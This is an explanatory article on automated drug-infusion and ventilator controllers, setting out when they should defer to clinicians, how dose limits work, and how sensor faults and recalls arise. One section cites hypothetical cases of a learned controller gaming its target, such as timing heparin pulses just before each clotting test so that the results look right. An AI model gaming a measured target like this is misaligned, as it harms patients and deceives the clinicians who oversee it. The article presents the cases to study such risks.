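# When automated drug delivery and ventilator systems should ask clinicians for help

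## How machines give drugs and control breathing, and why they need to ask

Automated drug delivery and ventilator systems repeatedly measure a patient, calculate a drug dose or ventilator setting, and apply it without waiting for approval. Engineers call this closed-loop control. Some systems infuse anaesthetics, insulin or drugs that raise blood pressure. Others adjust the oxygen and pressure that a ventilator delivers to a patient who cannot breathe unaided. These systems save staff from making many small corrections, and they keep working when nobody is at the bedside. But nobody reviews most of their decisions, so designers have to decide in advance which situations should go to a doctor or nurse.

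*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), divides an automated drug delivery or ventilator system into a sensor, a control algorithm (the controller) and an actuator, such as a pump or a gas blender. The sensor measures something in the patient, the controller compares it with a target, and the actuator delivers the treatment. The patient's response affects the next measurement, which closes the loop. A second drug, a meal or a change of position can also affect the measurement. The sensor often measures the quantity that matters only indirectly. For example, a finger clip estimates the oxygen saturation of arterial blood through the skin (SpO2), and the estimate can drift from the true value.

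### One adjustment of a blood-pressure drug

Noradrenaline, also called norepinephrine, raises blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Patients in septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure collapse, often need a continuous infusion of it, and staff then have to wean them off. Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008) used a computer to do this weaning in a French intensive care unit, as they report in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*.

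The target was a mean arterial pressure of 65 to 75 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The monitor supplied a reading every 10 seconds, giving 42 readings over seven minutes. Flushing the arterial line or drawing blood from it produces false values, so the computer discarded known artefacts and ran the readings through a median filter. This gave it a pressure and a change in pressure, which it converted by fuzzy logic into an increase or decrease of 1 to 20% in the pump rate. Fuzzy logic replaces sharp cut-offs with degrees, so a pressure of 64 can count as partly "low" and partly "normal", and the rules for both contribute to the result. The cycle repeated every seven minutes.

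One kind of change needed human approval. If the computer proposed two successive 20% increases while the pump was running above 1 mg an hour, an alarm sounded, and a member of the medical team examined the patient and accepted or rejected the proposal. For example, if the pump is at 1.5 mg an hour and the pressure keeps falling, the computer makes the first increase, to 1.8, without approval. The second would take the rate to 2.16, so the alarm sounds. At 0.5 mg an hour, the same two increases would not set off the alarm. The alarm depended on the dose and how fast it was rising, not on an estimate of how likely the computer was to be right.

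The 19 patients on the automatic system came off noradrenaline after a median of 28.5 hours, compared with 57.5 hours for the 20 whose doctors set the dose. Seven patients in each group died within 28 days. The team had chosen the seven-minute interval by judgement, and then found that a peak in the pump rate took about 15 minutes to produce a peak in pressure. The controller was therefore making a second change before the first had taken full effect. A controller that does this cannot distinguish a patient who is resistant to the drug from one who is slow to respond.

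Newer systems act much faster. Rinehart, Desebbe and colleagues (2022), in *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, connected a monitor, a laptop and a pump in 12 patients having abdominal surgery, and the laptop changed the noradrenaline rate about five times a minute. It used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, the workhorse of industrial engineering, whose standard form is

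u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

Here e is the gap between target and measured pressure, u is the controller's output, and the three constants set how strongly the controller reacts to the present gap, the gap accumulated so far and how the gap is changing. Separate rules capped the infusion rate and how quickly it could change. Systolic pressure, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, stayed within 10% of its target for a median of 92% of the time. An investigator supervised every case, and a backup pump was connected but set to a rate of zero. Neither was needed, which is encouraging, but 12 closely supervised operations are little evidence of how the system would perform without supervision.

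### Adaptive ventilation: INTELLiVENT-ASV

A ventilator has more to adjust than a syringe pump. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a ventilator mode from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, uses one control loop for removing carbon dioxide and another for supplying oxygen. The company's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024) describes the rules for both in unusual detail.

The carbon dioxide loop adjusts minute volume, the amount of air moved in and out each minute, between 70 and 200% of a standard value for the patient's size. The measurement it uses depends on whether the patient is making any effort to breathe. If the patient is passive, making no effort, the loop uses the carbon dioxide level at the end of each exhalation, and takes the second-highest value in eight breaths as the best approximation to the level in arterial blood. The machine increases ventilation when this value is above the target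 range and reduces it when the value is below.

The loop switches to adjusting support by the patient's own breathing rate after the patient starts five consecutive breaths, provided exhaled carbon dioxide is not too high. It increases support when breathing is fast, which suggests fatigue, and reduces it when breathing is slow. The lower limit of the acceptable range is the machine's calculated target rate plus 2 breaths a minute, and the upper limit is the target plus a tenth of the minute-volume percentage. With a target of 15 and a setting of 100%, the range is 17 to 25 breaths a minute. The loop switches back after five machine-driven breaths in a row, or if carbon dioxide is more than 3 mmHg over the upper limit.

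The oxygen loop uses SpO2 to adjust the fraction of oxygen in the delivered gas (FiO2) and the pressure kept in the lungs after the patient breathes out (PEEP).

| Setting | When the patient needs more | When the patient needs less |
|---|---|---|
| FiO2 | Up by 10% of its current value every 30 seconds | Down by 5% of its current value every 60 seconds |
| PEEP | Up by 1 cmH2O every 6 minutes | Down by 1 cmH2O every 6 minutes |

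From 40% oxygen, the ventilator's next step up is to 44% and its next step down is to 38%. If the patient's oxygen saturation falls into an emergency zone, the ventilator goes straight to 100%. The software raises oxygen faster than it lowers it because of a clinical judgement, presumably that too little oxygen is a more urgent danger than too much.

Clinicians still control many of the settings and decisions. Staff enter the patient's height and sex, which the software uses to calculate a predicted body weight, and indicate whether the patient has acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe inflammatory failure of the lungs), long-standing high carbon dioxide, or brain injury. They can shift the target ranges and limit PEEP, and they choose which of the three controls run automatically. They must also check the displayed values against blood samples. The software can reduce support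 and run a trial of unaided breathing by itself, but the physician decides whether to take out the breathing tube.

When the SpO2 or carbon dioxide signal is unreliable for more than 30 seconds, the ventilator freezes the control loop that depends on it and sounds an alarm. A low-priority alarm means that a loop has reached its limit, and a high-priority alarm means that PEEP or minute volume is swinging widely within a short time.

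### Rules, models of the body, and learned policies

All these controllers follow a policy, a rule that maps a patient's state to an action. They differ in where the policy comes from, and the FDA guidance distinguishes three sources.

A rule-based controller applies something like a decision table taken from clinical guidelines. Anyone can read the rules, but evidence for a rule may not carry over to a machine that applies it. In an example from the FDA, researchers tested a table with one dose change an hour, but a device applies it more often, which may make the treatment different even though the rules are the same.

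A model-based controller uses equations that describe, for example, how an anaesthetic spreads through the body's tissues and how strongly the brain responds to each concentration. Engineers can inspect the equations and test the controller on simulated patients, but it can perform poorly when the equations don't fit a real patient.

In machine learning, the policy comes from data. The most important kind for dosing is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from the rewards that follow actions, usually using past records in medicine. It may find patterns that no guideline contains, but it can be hard to see why it selects a given dose or to predict how it will behave with a patient unlike those in the records.

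Commercial products mix these approaches. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* (March 2026), INTELLiVENT-ASV takes its oxygen steps from published guidance on ARDS and chooses breath size and rate using equations for the work of breathing. *ACTiVE* summarises a large randomised trial in which the mode did not increase the number of days patients spent alive and off the ventilator. Some patients were already on the mode when they entered the trial, which suggests that a few of the Dutch and Swiss hospitals involved were using it as ordinary care. Hamilton Medical's *What is INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2017) notes that the mode is not available in the United States and some other markets. Insulin pumps that adjust themselves from a glucose sensor have also been on sale for years.

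Automatic noradrenaline is at an earlier stage. In *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) found six randomised trials with a total of 215 patients. The machines kept blood pressure on target for about 34 percentage points more of the time than staff did, mostly over a few hours around surgery. They were not shown to reduce complications or length of stay. The controllers used fuzzy logic, PID formulas and predictive rules, and the review describes none that learned its policy from patient records. Researchers are still studying learned policies for drugs and ventilators on past records and in simulation. The FDA guidance allows for such policies but makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, and it advises manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency.

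### When a machine should decline to act

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest early account of what users should be able to expect from a learned system. It lists eleven hazards, most of which concern prediction tools. Some apply to software already close to clinical use, such as opaque reasoning, or training that treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. Others involve the people and practices around the software, such as staff growing complacent, or a system still recommending a withdrawn drug because its data predate the withdrawal. The hazards furthest from current use apply to machines that keep learning at the bedside, which might try dangerously large doses to see what works, or need more supervision than anyone can provide.

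The hazard most relevant to asking for help is what they call an unsafe failure mode, in which the system gives an answer even though it has no confidence in it or lacks the information to give one. They propose that the system withhold its answer when its confidence is low, when data are missing, or when the case falls outside its training data.

Unfamiliar cases are the hardest of these to catch, because machine-learning systems can be poor at recognising them and may keep giving confident answers. Challen and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney injury whose false positives rose as the condition became less common, and an eye-scan system that worked on one make of scanner but not on another. A busy clinician may well accept such answers without checking them, which is known as automation bias.

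A diagnostic program that declines to answer leaves the doctor where they were before, but an infusion pump has no such neutral option. Noradrenaline wears off very quickly, so stopping it is drastic, and holding the last rate is still a choice of dose. A controller that declines therefore needs a fallback mode, a safe state that it enters when it stops automatic control.

A machine can also harm a patient while meeting its target, as two of Challen and colleagues' hypothetical examples show. In one, an autonomous ventilator finds a strategy that keeps oxygen levels good in the short term while slowly damaging the lungs. In the other, a machine gives heparin, which prevents clots, and is rewarded according to a blood test of clotting time. It learns to give a pulse of heparin just before each test, so every result looks right while the patient's clotting is out of control between tests. None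 of the conditions for withholding an answer need apply in either case. The data are complete, the patient may be entirely typical, and the machine's prediction that it will hit the target may be correct. A better estimate of uncertainty would not expose the problem, because the target itself is wrong. Someone has to check an outcome that the controller is not using as its target.

Something close to this has happened with a real ventilator. *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2013) followed 100 patients on an earlier version of INTELLiVENT-ASV. In two of them, the gap between exhaled and blood carbon dioxide widened, the blood became severely acidic, and staff switched off the carbon dioxide loop for a day. This gap can widen when air reaches parts of the lung that receive little blood, because exhaled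 carbon dioxide then reads low while the level in the blood climbs. A controller that holds the exhaled figure in range then delivers too little ventilation. The study, whose team included Hamilton Medical's research department, reported no safety events in 392 days of ventilation, with full automation for 95% of the time. That good record depended on people taking blood samples, which show the problem at once.

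### Four reasons to ask

Machines need clinicians' help in situations that call for quite different responses, and a designer who treats these situations alike will end up with one vague alarm.

The simplest reason for a machine to ask for help is a device fault, meaning that a sensor, a pump or the link between them has stopped working properly. The FDA's examples include movement that corrupts a reading and a pump that delivers a different amount from the one commanded. The clinician who responds has to restore the equipment and run the treatment by hand in the meantime. It isn't always clear whether a problem is a device fault. In seven of Arnal and colleagues' patients, staff turned off the oxygen loop for a day because the SpO2 reading was poor, and five of the seven were in shock. The sensor may have been working, with too little blood reaching the skin for it to read, but the controller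 still lacked a reliable reading.

Patients can also respond unexpectedly when the equipment is working. Patients vary in their sensitivity to a drug, the same patient's response can change over a day, and other treatments can interfere. If the noradrenaline dose has gone up by 44% and blood pressure has not changed, the patient may be bleeding and needs a diagnosis. Giving more of the drug could hide the problem for a while.

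The system can also be uncertain about the best action, such as which dose to give, even when the measurements are sound and the patient's response is unremarkable. Some of this uncertainty is epistemic, meaning the system has data on too few similar cases. For example, a heparin dosing policy learned from patient records might be used on a patient with both liver and kidney failure, a combination that appears only a few times in those records. More such records would reduce the uncertainty. The rest is aleatoric, meaning more data of the same kind would not remove it. Two patients with identical charts can react differently to the same dose, and more charts recording the same variables would not show which patient will react which way.

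What the system should ask for depends on whether the doubt is epistemic or aleatoric. If it is epistemic, an experienced clinician may know things that the records do not contain. A clinician looking at the same chart is also guessing when the doubt is aleatoric, so it is often useful to ask for a new measurement. For example, staff took over PEEP for one of Arnal and colleagues' patients with ARDS and set it from the pressure across the lung itself, which INTELLiVENT-ASV does not use.

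The remaining reason to ask is that a choice depends on the patient's values or goals, which is not in Challen and colleagues' list. Deeper sedation may spare a dying patient distress but also prevent a last conversation with their family. A ventilator may correctly report that a patient has passed a breathing trial, but removing the tube is a more serious step if the patient has said they would refuse to have it put back. In these cases, the machine might predict every outcome accurately and still have no basis for choosing between them. A confidence threshold will not flag such decisions, so staff have to identify them before automatic treatment starts and leave them to someone who can talk to the patient or the family.

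## Deciding what the machine may do alone

People should clearly handle conversations about a patient's goals. Most decisions about an infusion or a ventilator are smaller and far more frequent, and someone has to determine in advance which ones the machine makes alone, which it proposes to a clinician, and which it leaves to staff.

In *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) set out a scale of autonomy from 0 (no AI) to 4. At level 1, clinicians see a recommended dose and can ignore it. At level 2, the machine changes the dose itself while a doctor keeps watch. At level 3, nobody watches continuously, and the machine alerts staff when it is very uncertain. Level 4 has no human backup, which they consider unrealistic and perhaps never desirable in medicine. Level 3 is the difficult one, because the machine has to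 detect when its own output may be wrong. Festor and colleagues also assign responsibility for the final decision to "AI" from level 3 upwards, which leaves open which person or company answers for a bad dose.

It is more useful to assign a level of automation to each decision than to the whole machine, because one device can work at several levels. Merouani and colleagues' computer made most noradrenaline changes alone but needed approval for a second large increase at a high dose. INTELLiVENT-ASV sets the oxygen by itself but leaves decisions about the breathing tube to the physician.

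### Sorting decisions by the harm an error would do

What the machine may do alone depends mainly on how severe an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, how fast it would do harm, and how well anyone can measure the result.

With insulin, which lowers blood sugar, the potential harm from changing the dose depends heavily on the direction of the change. Too much insulin can injure the brain, and a sedated patient cannot report feeling unwell. An hour of too little usually does much less damage. A designer can therefore let the machine cut the dose freely but limit increases.

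Staff can reverse low blood sugar with intravenous glucose if they know about it. Removing a breathing tube is harder to undo because reinserting it has its own risks.

If a wrong dose does harm within minutes, clinicians have little time to correct it, which is a reason to require their approval first. But a patient whose oxygen level is collapsing can't wait for approval, so INTELLiVENT-ASV goes straight to 100% oxygen. A reasonable compromise is to let the machine take the protective step alone and ask about the rest. This doesn't work for every drug. With noradrenaline, for example, neither raising nor lowering the dose is reliably the safe choice.

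How often a patient is measured affects how soon anyone would notice a mistake. A sensor that reads blood sugar every few minutes soon shows whether the last dose change worked, while staff may test clotting in a patient on heparin only every few hours. A measurement can also miss part of a drug's effect. For example, insulin moves potassium from the blood into cells, which a glucose sensor doesn't detect. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify cases where doctors would normally assess the whole patient but the device will use a single variable.

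The machine may decide alone when an error would be mild, reversible, slow to cause harm and easy to detect. If one of these conditions is not met, the machine may still be able to propose an action. Staff should make the decision if an error would be grave and permanent, or if nothing measures the outcome that matters.

### What clinicians and data scientists would hand over

For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked developers and prospective users of these systems how much AI should do. They identified six core tasks in intensive care, drawing on observations of 30 morning shifts. Nineteen data scientists from universities and industry then took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. It ended after three rounds, when agreement on every task had passed 70%. The team also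 interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses.

| Task | Role the data scientists chose for AI | Agreement, round 1 to round 3 | Said AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | Works without human input | 64% to 73% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | Could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 90% to 90% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | Could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 82% to 100% | 92% |
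| Prescribing medication or treatment | Helps people, who are always needed | 82% to 90% | 92% |
| Diagnosis | Helps people, who are always needed | 82% to 90% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | No useful role | 90% to 90% | 0% |

The clinicians mostly agreed, although all of them wanted AI to help with diagnosis as long as they had the final say. They wanted AI monitoring to be good enough that they didn't have to check it. One nurse said that checking it was a "double effort" that left less time for the patient.

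The answer on prescribing does not necessarily rule out closed-loop drug delivery, because the question combined two decisions, starting a treatment and adjusting it. A doctor who prescribes noradrenaline with a target pressure has started a treatment, and a controller that then changes the rate by 5% is carrying it out. The resident physician who objected most firmly said that the system must not directly initiate a therapy, which leaves room for a machine to adjust a treatment someone else has started.

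The conditions for choosing a level of automation matter as much as the level itself. Bienefeld and colleagues argue that clinicians can be accountable only if they can interpret, predict and control the system. If they can't, an unreliable system should not be used, or someone else, such as the supplier, should be responsible for it. For a system that is almost perfectly reliable but that people can't control, Bienefeld and colleagues recommend full automation, because a person who can't supervise effectively adds little safety. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on near-perfect reliability, which no study of drug dosing in varied, very ill patients has shown.

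The survey collected experts' forecasts and did not test any machine. The paper reports a single dissenting expert as 9.1%, which is one in 11 rather than one in 19, so some of the results may rest on fewer than 19 answers.

### The York project on infusion pumps

In a project funded through a University of York programme, safety consultants, NHS Digital and clinicians in Derby examined what a machine may do alone when giving intravenous drugs in intensive care. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* lists four use scenarios at different levels of automation.

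*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of giving insulin to a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis. In the manual version, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, programs the pump and adjusts the rate after each blood sugar test. In the automated version, barcodes replace the manual checks and the pump programs itself, alerting the nurse only if something in the records, such as a steroid prescription, makes the standard protocol likely to fail. In the autonomous version, the pump also selects the protocol, monitors blood sugar continuously and adapts the rate to the patient within preset limits.

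The team discussed the scenarios with 26 people: four former intensive-care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. Staff worried about losing the skills they would need if the pump failed, and about colleagues trusting it too much. They also doubted that it would save much time. One nurse said that adjusting a pump takes seconds and she does it while assessing the patient anyway, so removing the task could remove a reason to look at the patient. The pump was hypothetical, and the staff and patients came from one English hospital, so the interviews are better evidence of what concerns people have than of how common or serious those concerns are.

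The project used three methods for its hazard analysis. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method traces how variation in one part of everyday work affects the others. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach identifies the errors possible at each step of a task. The third was NHS Digital's SMART approach. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, report four kinds of problem from this work: handing over control, accommodating the way staff adapt their work, automation bias, and supervising a machine while also using it.

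One of their examples falls between acting alone and asking for help. The pump estimates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different insulin scale and a 30% chance that the current one is right. It switches scales and displays an "uncertainty marker" for the clinician. That may be acceptable for a change that staff can easily reverse, but it is a poor substitute for approval when the patient could be harmed before anyone notices the marker.

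The project's six recommendations are:

- Developers should consider the patient's experience and relationship with clinicians.
- Training should preserve core clinical skills and cover the limitations of AI.
- Hospitals should consider creating specialist AI roles.
- Hazard analysis should cover the whole clinical pathway.
- Designs should support awareness of the situation, handover and variation in how people work.
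- Regulators should promote existing good practice and set up an integrated safety framework for AI.

These are sensible but general, and a hospital would still have to work out who decides what, and at what dose.

### What must be true before the machine starts

Entry criteria are the facts about the patient, the device and the surroundings that a machine needs before automatic treatment begins. For insulin, they might include the patient's weight, type of diabetes, feeding, steroid use and potassium level, and a sensor reading that matches a blood sample.

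Collecting these facts automatically is harder than the York scenarios suggest. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of US hospitals that connect pumps to electronic records at only 9% to 15%. In the other hospitals, a nurse would have to enter the steroid prescription and remember to update it.

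Strict criteria can also clash with how people work. The York team found that nurses sometimes gave a drug before the doctor had written the prescription, because the patient needed it and the doctor was busy. A pump that requires an electronic order before starting would prevent this, and staff would probably work around it. The team's proposed design allows a manual override, then reminds the doctor to complete the order. This override is reasonable for missing paperwork but not for a missing potassium result.

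Conditions that met the entry criteria at the start of treatment can change. If a patient's tube feeding stops at midnight, an insulin dose that was right at 11 pm may soon be too high. Some criteria therefore need rechecking throughout treatment, and a change in any of them should prompt the system to ask a clinician for help.

When automatic treatment ends, exit criteria require the machine to report the state of the patient and device and how much drug the patient has received. The FDA also recommends that, before automatic control resumes, the device prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Without this information, its record of the dose would be wrong and its safety limits would be too loose.

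### Limits that do not depend on the machine's judgement

The FDA suggests several constraints on delivery, and four matter most for an infusion. A maximum rate prevents a single extreme dose. A limit on total dose guards against treatment that is only slightly too strong but continues for many hours. A limit on the rate of change keeps one bad reading from causing a sudden jump. The fourth limit applies to drug the patient has received but that has not yet taken effect.

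A simple rule can combine the maximum rate with the limit on increases:

new rate = min(proposed rate, maximum rate, old rate + largest allowed increase)

Suppose the pump is giving 1 unit of insulin an hour, the maximum is 4, and the largest allowed increase is 1. These values, and all the insulin values below, are illustrative and not for treating patients. If a false sensor reading leads the controller to propose 12 units an hour, the pump goes only to 2, which leaves time for another measurement before the next increase.

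Limiting the drug still to act requires a running total:

A(t) = Σ dᵢ · f(t − tᵢ)

Here dᵢ is a dose given at time tᵢ, and f is the fraction that has yet to take effect. Suppose f falls linearly from 1 to 0 over an hour. A pump that has run at 4 units an hour for at least an hour then has 2 units still to act. If a nurse gives another 2 units by hand, the total is 4. With a limit of 3, the pump has to stop until the total falls back to 3, which takes about 11 minutes. A limit like this addresses the overlapping dose changes in Merouani and colleagues' controller.

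These limits work even when the system is confidently wrong, because they do not depend on its confidence. A proposal of 12 units exceeds a maximum of 4 whether the policy gives it a 51% or a 99% chance of being right. The limits should run in separate software that the policy cannot alter. The FDA gives the example of a machine that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas, which should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, whatever its controller calculates.

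But limits can't catch a harmful dose that falls within them. One unit of insulin an hour may be too much for a patient who has stopped eating. Limits also can't catch a wrong target or the wrong drug in the syringe, and a maximum doesn't prevent underdosing. They have no effect when a pump is used without its drug library, the stored list of drugs and dose limits. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* cites a study that found errors in as many as 60% of infusions, including unauthorised drugs and pumps used without their library.

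A limit can also hide a problem if the pump stays at its maximum. A staff member in the York interviews described insulin running at the top of its range while the patient's blood sugar stayed at 25, and asked, "At what point does it say, there's something really not happening right here?" The FDA recommends warning the user when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. Every limit therefore needs a condition that triggers a request for help and a person to receive it.

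### A table of authority for insulin

The table below applies this to the patient in the York project's scenarios. Blood sugar is in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), with a target of 6 to 10, and every value is illustrative.

| Decision | Who decides | Limit | What triggers a request | Person to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start automatic control | Staff | All entry criteria met; sensor within 1 mmol/L of a blood sample | Missing information, or readings that disagree | Bedside nurse |
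| Raise the rate | Machine | Up to 4 units an hour, rising by at most 1 every 30 minutes | Sugar above 20 for an hour at any rate | Intensive-care doctor |
| Go above 4 units an hour | Machine proposes | 6 units an hour; approval expires after 2 hours | Sugar above 15 after an hour at 4 units | Intensive-care doctor |
| Lower or pause insulin | Machine | None on the size of the cut | Sugar below 5, or a pause of 30 minutes | Bedside nurse |
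| Add insulin while earlier doses are still acting | Machine | 3 units still to act | At the limit for 15 minutes | Bedside nurse |
| Continue after a large total dose | Machine proposes | 40 units in 12 hours | Total reaches 40 units | Intensive-care doctor |
| Change the target range | Staff | Fixed until staff change it | Feeding stops or steroids start | Intensive-care doctor |
| Give glucose for low sugar | Staff | Pump contains only insulin | Sugar below 4 | Bedside nurse, then doctor |

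Suppose the patient's blood sugar is 25 and the pump starts at 1 unit an hour. After 90 minutes it reaches its maximum, 4 units an hour. If the only trigger were an hour at the maximum, the doctor would not be called for two and a half hours. With the trigger in the second row, the doctor is called after one hour, when the pump has just reached 3 units an hour. The doctor might find a disconnected line or a new steroid prescription, and raising the maximum would not fix either.

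The table would need changes for other patients and drugs. Someone with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, so even a pause in delivery would need a strict time limit. For heparin, the machine might be allowed one dose change per clotting test. Reductions would need a limit too, because too little heparin lets clots form.

### Narrow limits or wide ones

Narrow limits on what the machine may do alone restrict it to patients similar to those its designers studied. It then handles fewer unfamiliar cases and relies less on recognising them, which is the hardest requirement at Festor and colleagues' level 3. Engineers can also test a small range of doses and conditions more thoroughly.

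The drawback is more handovers, and Sujan and colleagues point out that handovers between people are already vulnerable moments. The intensive care unit at the Derby hospital in the project has 16 beds, and patients there can receive 6 to 12 infusions at once. If every infusion had its own controller and each controller made one request per shift, staff in a full unit would receive 96 to 192 requests per shift.

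Narrow limits also reduce the benefit of automation. They tend to exclude unstable patients, who need the most adjustments and might gain the most from automatic control. Staff would still manage the hardest cases, but with less practice because the machine would handle the easy ones.

It makes sense to start with narrow limits and widen them one decision at a time, beginning where errors are reversible and easy to measure. The FDA recommends logging mode changes and clinicians' interventions, and a hospital could use that log to see which requests led to a different action. If doctors approve 98 of 100 proposals to exceed 4 units an hour, the limit may be too low. But the doctors may also be approving proposals without checking them, so someone should review a sample of those cases before raising the limit.

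## Detecting bad measurements, failed delivery and unexpected patient responses

The limits in the insulin table protect a patient only if the blood sugar reading is roughly accurate and the pump delivers what the controller orders, so a device has to keep checking both. It makes sense to check the signal first, then compare it with other sensors, then confirm delivery, and finally check whether the patient responded as predicted, because each check depends on the ones before it. For example, it is pointless to compare a predicted response with a ten-minute-old blood pressure.

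### Is the signal present, plausible and fresh?

A missing signal is the easiest fault to detect, provided the fault is reported to the controller. A monitor might show a warning symbol beside a poor SpO2 reading but send the controller only the number. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to consider how information about signal quality reaches the control algorithm and what the algorithm does with poor or missing data.

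Plausibility checks compare a reading with what a body can do. A mean arterial pressure of 300 mmHg is almost certainly false. A pressure that stays at exactly 72 for five minutes is also suspicious, because real blood pressure varies with every breath. Sudden changes are harder to judge. If the pressure drops from 75 to 20 within a few seconds, a nurse may be drawing blood from the line or the heart may have stopped. Software that discards every implausible value will therefore discard evidence of some emergencies. Smoothing can also delay detection, because a median taken over seven minutes of readings barely registers a collapse until it has lasted about three and a half minutes. The controller can reasonably refuse to dose on a suspect reading, but a separate alarm should still respond to it.

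Old readings are easy to miss because they look like new ones. In February 2025, Tandem Diabetes Care told some users of its insulin pumps to turn off Control-IQ+, the software that adjusts their insulin, because it handled gaps in the sensor data wrongly. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), if glucose was above 255 mg/dL (about 14 mmol/L) at the start or end of a gap, the software filled in a false trend. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin, even if the sensor readings on either side of the gap were accurate. That recall covered 85 pumps, and a second, described in the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), covered another 63.

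Every reading needs a time stamp and an age limit, which depends on how fast the patient's condition can change. A glucose reading from 15 minutes ago may still be of some use, but a blood pressure reading that old is useless for adjusting noradrenaline. If the software fills in a missing value, it should label that value as an estimate.

### How five common measurements fail

| Measurement | How it can mislead | Useful comparison |
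|---|---|---|
| Pulse oximetry (SpO2) | Movement or poor blood flow spoils the signal. Accuracy falls at low saturations. Carbon monoxide makes it read too high, and it reads too high more often in people with darker skin. | Pulse rate from the heart's electrical signal; arterial blood sample |
| Exhaled carbon dioxide | A leak or blocked sampling tube lowers the reading. So does poor blood flow to the lungs, even while carbon dioxide in the blood is rising. | Shape of the exhaled trace; arterial blood sample |
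| Brain-wave index of anaesthesia | Muscle activity and electrical surgical tools add noise. Some drugs move the index without a matching change in consciousness. Processing adds a delay. | Raw brain-wave trace; expected drug level |
| Continuous glucose sensor | It measures fluid under the skin, which lags behind blood by several minutes. Lying on the sensor can lower the reading, and some medicines interfere with some models. | Finger-prick blood test |
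| Clotting test for heparin | The result describes the blood when staff drew it, perhaps an hour or more earlier. Heparin left in the sampling line makes clotting look too slow. | Sampling time; fresh sample from another site |

The brain-wave index condenses the brain's electrical activity into a number, usually from 0 for no activity to about 100 for fully awake. Muscle relaxants can lower the number in a patient who is still conscious, partly because they remove electrical activity from the forehead muscles. A controller would then reduce the anaesthetic, and the paralysed patient could not move to show that anything was wrong. The FDA lists muscle relaxants among the influences that manufacturers should study, along with vasopressors, movement and electrocautery, which uses electric current to cut tissue or stop bleeding.

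The main problem with clotting tests is timing. Suppose staff draw blood at noon, halve the heparin rate at 12:30 because of an earlier result, and receive the noon result at 1:15. If that result shows too much heparin, a controller that treats it as current will cut the rate again. The controller needs to match the result to the dose running at noon and account for the 12:30 reduction.

The FDA points out that a sensor may work well on its own but still be unsuitable for a closed loop. A person who sees a glucose reading of 4 mmol/L can notice that they feel thirsty rather than shaky and do a finger-prick test, whereas a controller has only the reading.

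### Do independent sensors agree?

Comparing two sensors can expose a false reading that looks plausible. If the oximeter counts a pulse of 60 while the heart's electrical signal shows 110 beats a minute, the oximeter may not be following the pulse, and its oxygen reading is doubtful too. The disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one, but only if it does not share a fault with one of the others. For example, two oximeters on the cold fingers of a patient in shock may both fail for the same reason.

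Some disagreement is normal. If the errors of two sensors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

σ_difference = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two blood pressure measurements have independent errors with standard deviations of 4 and 5 mmHg, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 6.4 mmHg. A gap of 10 mmHg is then unremarkable, but a gap of 20 mmHg is about three standard deviations and worth investigating.

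The calculation assumes that the sensors measure the same thing at the same moment. A glucose sensor that lags ten minutes behind the blood will read 1 mmol/L too high while blood glucose is falling by 0.1 mmol/L a minute. The illustrative entry rule in the insulin table, agreement within 1 mmol/L, could therefore reject a working sensor because staff tested it while glucose was changing quickly. It would be better to compare sensor and blood readings when glucose is steady, or to correct for the trend.

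### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

The FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus are glucose sensors worn on the skin, and some insulin pumps use their readings to set the dose. Their manufacturer, Abbott (2025), announced on 24 November 2025 that some of these sensors could read too low. The company traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it involved about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of which had already been used or had expired. It had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States.

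The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths reported by 7 January 2026. The agency classed the recall as its most serious type. The figures cover everyone who used the sensors, including people who inject insulin by hand, so they don't show how much of the harm came through automated pumps. An injury report also doesn't prove that the sensor caused the injury.

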